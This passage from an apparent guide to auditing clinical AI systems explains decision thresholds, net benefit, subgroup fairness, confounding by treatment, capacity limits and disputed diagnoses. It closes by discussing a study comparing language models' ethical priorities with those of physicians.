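Suppose a second clinic sees the 1,000 patients from the running example plus 650 more like those in the lowest-risk row. Of those 650, 7 are ill. With a 10% cutoff, the AI flags the same 250 people in both clinics. Its sensitivity is 86% in the first clinic and 80% in the second, and its false-positive rate is 18% in the first and 11% in the second, even though it makes the same decision for people with the same risk. To reach 86% sensitivity in the second clinic, it would have to act on most of the patients with a 5 to 10% risk, for whom the expected harm of acting exceeds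 the benefit.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* that a single threshold is best for every group when the model is calibrated in each group and each error has the same consequences in each. They tested the alternative of penalizing models during training for unequal error rates, using the insurance records of 5.8 million Americans. The models predicted ten-year cardiovascular risk and could guide the use of statins. Small penalties made little difference, but large ones reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group, mainly by making the predicted probabilities less accurate. Adjusting the thresholds to correct for this recovered most of the loss but made the error rates unequal again.

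These results assume that the data capture illness equally well in every group. If doctors miss more heart attacks in one group, a model can match the records and still underestimate that group's risk. The results also assume there is enough treatment for everyone above the threshold.

Removing race from a model can make its probabilities less accurate. In a diabetes screening example from *Designing equitable algorithms*, a model without race and ethnicity would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened although they could expect to benefit. It would also screen about 9% of white patients although they could expect to be worse off for it.

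Net benefit has a gap of its own as a measure of fairness. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero in every group, even though it leaves a group with more illness worse off. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add the burden of illness back in:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

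Here λ (lambda) is the benefit of treating an ill person as a share of the benefit of not having the illness. It is 1 for a complete cure and 0 for a useless treatment. A group free of the illness scores 1, and a group in which everyone is ill and untreated scores 0.

They tested this on models used to refer people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme, using a 15% threshold and a λ of 0.58. The scores below are per 10,000 people.

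| Group | No one referred | Model that includes ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

The model helped every group and narrowed the gap between white and Asian people from 421 to 373. Without ethnicity as a predictor, it underestimated the risk for Asian people, and their score was 32 lower. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but it did so by making both groups worse off, so a narrower gap is not enough to show that a policy is fair.

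Subgroup net benefit also gives the right answer in Wang and colleagues' two-group example, because in both groups being well is worth 66 points more than being ill and untreated. They point out that if this difference were not the same in both groups, subgroup net benefit would fail in the same way as ordinary net benefit.

Choosing thresholds is harder when resources are scarce. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues limited lung cancer scans to 3% of the population and looked for the best combinations of one threshold for the most deprived fifth and another for everyone else. Across those combinations, the overall score varied by only 0.8 per 10,000, while the score for the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. A health service could reasonably give up a little overall benefit to help the people who are worst off. If an AI uses different thresholds for different groups, an auditor should therefore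 ask whether someone chose them, and why, before calling them a bias.

### Whose threshold should an AI match?

Patients and professionals may prefer different thresholds. For bowel scans, patients accepted over three times as many false alarms per extra case found as professionals did. The AI could match one group's threshold, a range that covers both, or each patient's own threshold.

Professionals have seen the results of both errors, know how often treatments work, and can see how one referral affects the queue, so there is a case for using their threshold. But they don't live with the outcome, and fear of blame for missed cases may influence them. Patients do live with the outcome, which is a strong reason to use their threshold, but they may misunderstand the harms and have little reason to consider the queue. A typical patient's threshold can also be wrong for many other patients.

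Some of the disagreement may be about facts. Professionals usually know more about the chance of each outcome, while patients have more authority over how good or bad it is. Pfohl and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds that reflect both patients' preferences and the evidence on how well the treatment works. A hospital could therefore combine professionals' estimates of how likely each outcome is with patients' ratings of how good or bad it would be, instead of asking either group for a threshold.

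People don't have to settle the dispute if they use a range of thresholds and one AI loses little at both ends. This approach fails when the range is too wide, as it is from 5% to 50% in the running example.

Another option is to average net benefit across people's thresholds, weighting each threshold by the share of people who hold it. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (Quintana, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) builds on a measure of this kind, which uses the thresholds of a group of clinicians. Suppose that a quarter of people have a threshold of 5%, half 10% and a quarter 20%. The AI in the running example then averages 66.9 net cases per 1,000 if it uses each person's own cutoff, and 64.5 if it uses 10% for everyone. The average is convenient, but the single cutoff that maximizes it can serve a minority badly, and averaging this way treats finding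 a case as worth the same to everyone.

Using each patient's own threshold would avoid these losses, if the AI could learn it. Language models make this more practical because a prompt can include the patient's weighting. But a single answer may be a poor measure of what someone wants. If a patient with a true threshold of 10% misreads the question and answers 50%, the AI would apply System A's cutoff. That patient would lose far more than patients with thresholds of 5% or 20% lose under a common cutoff of 10%.

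Personal thresholds are also harder to audit. Kerr and colleagues caution against using decision curves with them, because net benefit describes a population and has no clear meaning for one person. A person's estimated risk also depends partly on the population they are compared with. In one of their examples, the same biomarker result means a 1.6% risk in a population where 1% of people have the disease, and a 15.5% risk where 10% do. An auditor would have to test whether the AI's decisions follow the weighting each patient gives. In the triage study, some models only partly adjusted their decisions to the weighting they were given.

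The AI may not need to ask most patients how they weigh the two errors. If everyone's threshold lies between 5% and 20%, the 150 patients in the running example with a risk above 20% should all be treated, and the 650 with a risk below 5% should not. The advice would depend on the patient's threshold only for the remaining 200, so the AI could ask them and use the shared range for the other 800. This works best when the consequences fall mainly on the patient, as they do with a daily pill. If the action uses a scarce hospital bed, some of the harm falls on other patients, and the hospital has good reason to limit how far one person's threshold can lower the cutoff.

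## Decisions that do not reduce to two errors

The methods so far assume that a patient is either ill or well, that the AI either acts or doesn't, and that treating one patient has no effect on the others. Many medical decisions break at least one of these assumptions. An auditor can often adapt the methods by measuring something extra, but some disagreements about care are not about errors.

### When high risk does not mean high benefit

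A threshold on risk works for a preventive drug if the drug lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, because the people at highest risk gain the most. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of patients, so the threshold is a 10% risk of a heart attack.

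Now suppose that the drug lowers risk by a larger proportion in some patients than in others. It would lower one patient's 12% risk by a twentieth, or 0.6 percentage points, and another's 8% risk by a fifth, or 1.6 points. Only the second patient's reduction is larger than the 1% risk of the side effect, but an AI with a 10% threshold would treat only the first patient.

*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of SPRINT, a large trial of intensive blood pressure treatment, that used machine learning to estimate each participant's benefit. Intensive treatment lowered the risk of cardiovascular disease by 1.65 percentage points among people with a systolic pressure of at least 130, and by 9.36 points among people with a predicted benefit above zero. These averages don't show which group it would do more good in total to treat, because that also depends on the size of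 each group. The individual estimates are also hard to check, because nobody receives both intensive and standard treatment.

Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007), in *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, adapted decision curves to this problem. Their threshold, T, is the smallest absolute reduction in risk for which a patient would accept treatment:

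net benefit = decrease in event rate − share of patients treated × T

In one invented example, 40% of cancer patients die without chemotherapy and 35% die with it. A model recommends chemotherapy for 650 of 1,000 patients, and 35.5% of the 1,000 die if doctors follow its recommendations. If T is 5%, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.05 − 1 × 0.05 = 0, while following the model has a net benefit of 0.045 − 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.0125. Following the model leads to five more deaths than treating everyone, but it has the higher net benefit because it spares 350 people chemotherapy and a T of 5% means that 20 courses of treatment are as bad as one death.

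One method estimates the event rate under the model from randomised trial data, keeping only the patients whose random assignment matched the model's advice. It was applied to a model of chemotherapy for bowel cancer, with data on 3,302 patients from seven trials. Patients with intermediate values of T did better with the model. At best, using the model was equivalent to giving 25% fewer treatments with no more deaths or recurrences. Patients who would accept chemotherapy for a very small benefit, or only for a very large one, did worse, at worst by the equivalent of one extra death or recurrence per 143 patients.

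An auditor who has trial data can replace risk with predicted benefit throughout the audit. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* offers further checks, including a test of whether a model correctly identifies the patients whose benefit exceeds a given threshold.

### When the data already reflect treatment

A model learns from patients whom doctors were already treating, so a low predicted risk may mean that treatment worked. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had often given them intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

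Including treatment as a predictor doesn't solve the problem. PREDICT, a cardiovascular model from New Zealand, gives one woman on blood pressure drugs an 11% risk over five years. If a doctor changes the entry to "no drugs", the estimate falls to 8%. This is probably because doctors prescribe the drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, rather than because the drugs raise her risk.

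Such a model can do harm and still pass the usual tests. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives everyone palliative radiotherapy and wants to reduce overtreatment. It decides to treat only the patients whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

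Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy raises their six-month survival from 20% to 40%. The other half have a survival of 60% with or without it. If the centre switches from treating everyone to treating only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, the fast-growing group goes untreated, and ten more patients in every 100 die within six months. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because survival in the two groups is now further apart. A decision curve based on the old records would also favour the new policy, with a net benefit of 0.10 at the 50% threshold, against 0 for treating everyone, because the calculation counts every treated survivor as a success, including those who would have survived anyway.

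Calibration is no more reliable as a test. The model in this example becomes miscalibrated, but so does a model that leads doctors to treat high-risk patients effectively, because those patients then do better than predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting where doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was deployed. They prove that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes and so is useless for decisions.

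Preventive treatment can also distort the effective threshold that an auditor infers for an AI. Suppose an AI recommends a preventive drug to everyone whose risk without it is at least 12%, and the drug halves that risk. About 6% of the patients just above the cutoff will fall ill. An auditor who counted those cases would infer a weighting of about 16 to 1, when the correct figure is about 7 to 1. The problem doesn't arise if the AI diagnoses an illness that the patient already has.

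To fix this, van Geloven and colleagues recommend predicting each patient's risk both with and without the treatment. Randomised trials provide the cleanest data for this but are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Estimates from ordinary medical records depend on causal assumptions, for example that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. An auditor testing a language model should at least ask it for the risk "without treatment", since its estimate may otherwise be for a patient receiving ordinary care.

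### A missed stroke and a missed sprain

Quintana and colleagues note that net benefit assigns the same value to every true positive and the same harm to every false positive, whatever the predicted risk. That assumption can fail for a triage system that covers many conditions, where a missed stroke and a missed sprain may each count as one false negative.

Suppose that going to the emergency department brings 99 units of benefit to a person with a stroke and 1 unit to a person with a sprain, and that a needless visit does 1 unit of harm. Two people call after a fall. The first has a 2% chance of a stroke and no sprain. The second has a 40% chance of a sprain and no sign of a stroke. An AI with a 10% threshold for "any condition" would send only the second, but the expected benefits point the other way:

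| | Expected benefit of going | Expected harm of going | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of stroke | 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 | Go |
| 40% chance of sprain | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 | Stay |

An auditor can fix this by asking the AI for the probability of each serious condition and multiplying each probability by the benefit for that condition. This gives a threshold of 1% for stroke and 50% for sprain. An auditor who fitted a single threshold to all the AI's decisions would get a value between the two and might conclude that a sensible AI was inconsistent.

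Severity also varies within a condition. If the AI in the running example gives severe cases higher scores, the 14 people it misses at a 10% cutoff mostly have mild cases, and net benefit overstates the harm of missing them. If it tends to miss severe cases with unusual symptoms, net benefit understates the harm. Auditors can check which is happening by reading the missed patients' records.

### Several categories and several actions

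Some decisions involve more than two categories of illness. Quintana and colleagues studied models that sort patients with acute diarrhoea in Bangladesh into severe, some or no dehydration. They split the problem into two yes-or-no questions, each with its own range of thresholds:

| Question | Thresholds | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dehydration severe? | 5 to 15% | A miss is 5.7 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm |
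| Is there any dehydration? | 60 to 80% | A false alarm is 1.5 to 4 times as bad as a miss |

Patients with severe dehydration need intravenous fluids in hospital. The range of treatment thresholds is much higher for milder dehydration because missing a milder case does less harm and overtreatment is costly where resources are limited.

To combine the two results, they divide each net benefit by the prevalence of its category, so that a perfect model scores 1 on both questions, and then take a weighted average. They give severe dehydration a weight of about two-thirds. Suppose one model scores 0.6 on severe dehydration and 0.3 on any dehydration, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted averages are 0.50 and 0.47, so the first model is better. With equal weights, the averages would be 0.45 and 0.50, and the second model would be better.

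In the Bangladeshi data, the choice of weights didn't affect the comparison, because the new models for children under five and for older patients both did better than the World Health Organization's guidelines on both questions. Depending on the thresholds assumed, the children's model achieved 38 to 52% of the greatest possible benefit, and the model for older patients achieved 47 to 64%.

The weights are easy to misread because they are divided by prevalence. Quintana and colleagues describe them as how much more clinicians value a correct decision about severe dehydration. But if 10% of patients have severe dehydration and 50% have some degree of it, weights of two-thirds for severe and one-third for any dehydration make one severe case count as much as ten cases of any dehydration, rather than two. An auditor who asks clinicians for such weights should show them the value per patient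 that their answer implies.

One risk score may also guide several actions. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024), in *The continuous net benefit*, consider a cardiovascular score that guides both the prescription of statins and referral to a lifestyle programme. The two net benefits can't simply be added, because one is in units of ill people given statins and the other in units of ill people referred. If the programme is half as effective as statins, its net benefit counts half:

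total net benefit = net benefit for statins + ½ × net benefit for the programme

If the AI in the running example guided both actions, with a threshold of 10% for statins and 5% for the programme, the total would be 67.8 + ½ × 79.5 = 107.5 net cases per 1,000, measured in ill people given statins. This assumes neither action changes the other's effect.

For scores that guide too many actions to list, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues average over a continuous range of thresholds and give each threshold an importance of 1/(1/B + 1/H). If the benefit B is 10 and the harm H is 1, the importance is 0.91. If H is only 0.1, the importance falls to 0.10, because doctors lose little by giving a nearly harmless treatment to everyone. Someone still has to choose these values, and in their example the researchers chose the weights for lifestyle advice and monitoring after talking to one clinician.

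### When the queue sets the threshold

If beds or staff are limited, acting on one patient can mean not acting on another. Suppose the hospital in the running example endorses a threshold of 10%, which would select 250 of the 1,000 patients, but has fewer places than that:

| Places | Best cutoff | Net cases per 1,000, at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 10% | 67.8 |
| 150 | 20% | 63.3 |
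| 60 | 50% | 43.3 |

The last row describes System A, which used a 50% cutoff and failed the audit. In a hospital with 60 places, that cutoff would be the best available, even though the clinicians still consider a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm. An auditor therefore can't infer from a cutoff how the two errors were weighted without knowing whether places were scarce.

The hospital has to raise the cutoff. If it kept the cutoff at 10% and filled its 150 places from the 250 flagged patients in order of arrival, it would get only 150/250 of the full net benefit, or 40.7 net cases, compared with 63.3 if it raised the cutoff.

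When the number of places is fixed, the error weighting also does not affect which of two AIs is better. If each AI fills exactly 150 places, the one that finds more ill people must raise fewer false alarms, so it is better at any weighting. Flores and colleagues recommend net benefit for independent decisions, but note that for a fixed quota, simpler measures such as the share of selected patients who are ill rank models in the same order as net benefit.

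Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit a model can achieve within such limits its realized net benefit. One of their case studies is a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care when only three beds are free. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the benefit lost to the bed shortage, but each false positive in a converted bed does more harm.

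People don't always respond to an AI's recommendation, which complicates the choice of cutoff. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 people, each of whom has a 60% chance of requesting a service if the AI flags them and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The AI ranks them perfectly, and the service accepts requests at random. Flagging the top 40 produces an average of 30 requests. If there are 40 places, the AI should flag 60 people so that places don't go unused. If there are only 10, it should flag 30, to keep lower-risk people from taking places from higher-risk ones.

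In this example, leaving places unused is a much bigger mistake than flagging too many people. Chan and colleagues assume that people's risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 40 places, flagging 40 people instead of 60 reduces the average number of ill people served from 26 to 21. With 10 places, flagging 40 instead of 30 reduces it only from 7.1 to 7.0.

Chan and colleagues also ran simulations based on a sepsis warning system in eight New York hospitals. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the achievable benefit, and a model with an AUC of 0.806 could do up to 22.8% better than one with an AUC of 0.826. However, they measure benefit as the number of ill people served, so a false alarm does harm only by taking up a place. If needless treatment also harms the patient, the best threshold will often be higher.

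Alerts can use up staff attention in the same way. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) reports a model that, at its chosen threshold, catches 26.6% of deteriorations and produces about three false alerts for every true one. A lower threshold would produce more false alerts, and staff who see too many may begin to ignore every alert, including the true ones.

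Net benefit does not capture this effect because it assigns the same harm to every false alarm, however many there are. Suppose staff in the running example respond to 90% of alerts when the cutoff is 20%, but to only 60% when it is 5%. The lower cutoff flags 93 ill people instead of 72, but staff act on about 56 of them instead of 65. The higher cutoff is then better even for people with a 5% threshold, with 61 net cases compared with 48. An auditor can correct for this by measuring how often staff respond at each cutoff. The paper on intensive care suggests showing staff the risk score continuously and reserving alerts for the patients at highest risk.

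### When the diagnosis is in dispute

The effective threshold and net benefit both depend on knowing who was ill. Suppose a second panel of doctors reviews the running example and decides that 40 people whom the first panel called well were ill, 20 with scores of 10 to 20% and 20 with scores of 5 to 10%. The share of ill people just above the 10% cutoff rises from 14 to 34%, and the share just below it rises from 7 to 27%. The effective threshold is now about 30% instead of 10%, so the AI's decisions seem to give a missed case only about twice the weight of a false alarm, although none of them have changed.

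| Net cases per 1,000, at a 10% threshold | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 10% cutoff | 67.8 | 90.0 |
| 5% cutoff | 64.4 | 108.9 |

The AI has the right cutoff if judged by the first panel's diagnoses, but it should act on another 100 people under the second panel's. The ChatGPT Health results changed similarly when researchers counted borderline triage cases as emergencies.

If the panels disagree because the evidence is unclear, the auditor can count each disputed patient as half ill and half well, which gives 78.9 net cases for the 10% cutoff and 86.7 for the 5% cutoff. If they disagree about what should count as the illness, an average would represent neither view, so reporting both results is better. The AI's implied threshold doesn't change in either case.

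Even a small error rate in the reference test can reverse a result. Suppose the test finds everyone who is ill but also gives a positive result for 5% of well people. With a 5% cutoff, the AI leaves 650 people unflagged, of whom 7 are ill. The test would label about 39 of them as ill, or 6%. By the event-rate rule from Hoessly, the AI would then look worse than treating everyone at a 5% threshold, when in reality it is much better. If the test's error rates are known and are the same for all patients, the auditor can correct the figure:

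true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here that is (6.0% − 5%) / (100% − 5%), or about 1.1%, which matches the 7 people in 650.

### Values that are not error weightings

Two doctors may agree on every probability and on how bad each outcome is, yet disagree about whether to hold a suicidal patient in hospital against the patient's will. One may think the patient's refusal should usually be decisive. A threshold could be raised to reflect this respect for the patient's wishes, as if holding someone did more harm, but a belief that hospital stays do little good, for example, could lead to the same threshold.

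In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) measured such priorities with ValuePrism, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas they built, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. Each recommendation is labelled as promoting, violating or being neutral towards each of four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). Neither recommendation is better on every value. Twenty-five physicians answered each dilemma once, and 12 language models answered each ten times.

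In 82% of the dilemmas, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. The physicians were often split, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas no more than 70% of them chose the same option. A model was no more likely to vary its answer when the physicians disagreed.

Consistency becomes a concern when many people use the same chatbot. Patients who see different doctors encounter different priorities, but a single chatbot would give nearly all its users the same side of a question on which doctors disagree. Consistency isn't a fault in itself, and a physician asked the same question ten times might also give the same answer each time, though the study didn't test this.

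Chandak and colleagues estimated priorities by fitting a logistic model like the ones used to recover thresholds, but its inputs were the differences between the two options on the four values instead of a probability. They converted the results into shares that add up to 100%. Eight of the 12 AI models fell within the same distance of the physicians' pooled priorities as 95% of individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a share of 6 to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians.

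Falling within the physicians' range is a fairly easy test to pass. Each physician's priorities were estimated from just 50 answers, and the noise in those estimates makes the physicians look more different from one another than they are. The panel was also a convenience sample, mainly from American academic hospitals.

The labels are a more serious weakness. When eight physicians relabelled the dilemmas without seeing the original labels, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a value was involved, and few about whether an option promoted or violated it. With the new labels, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top priority, and only 2 kept the same order for all four values. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed much less. An auditor could therefore use ValuePrism to find models whose choices are unusual, but shouldn't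 rely on it to identify which value a model puts first.
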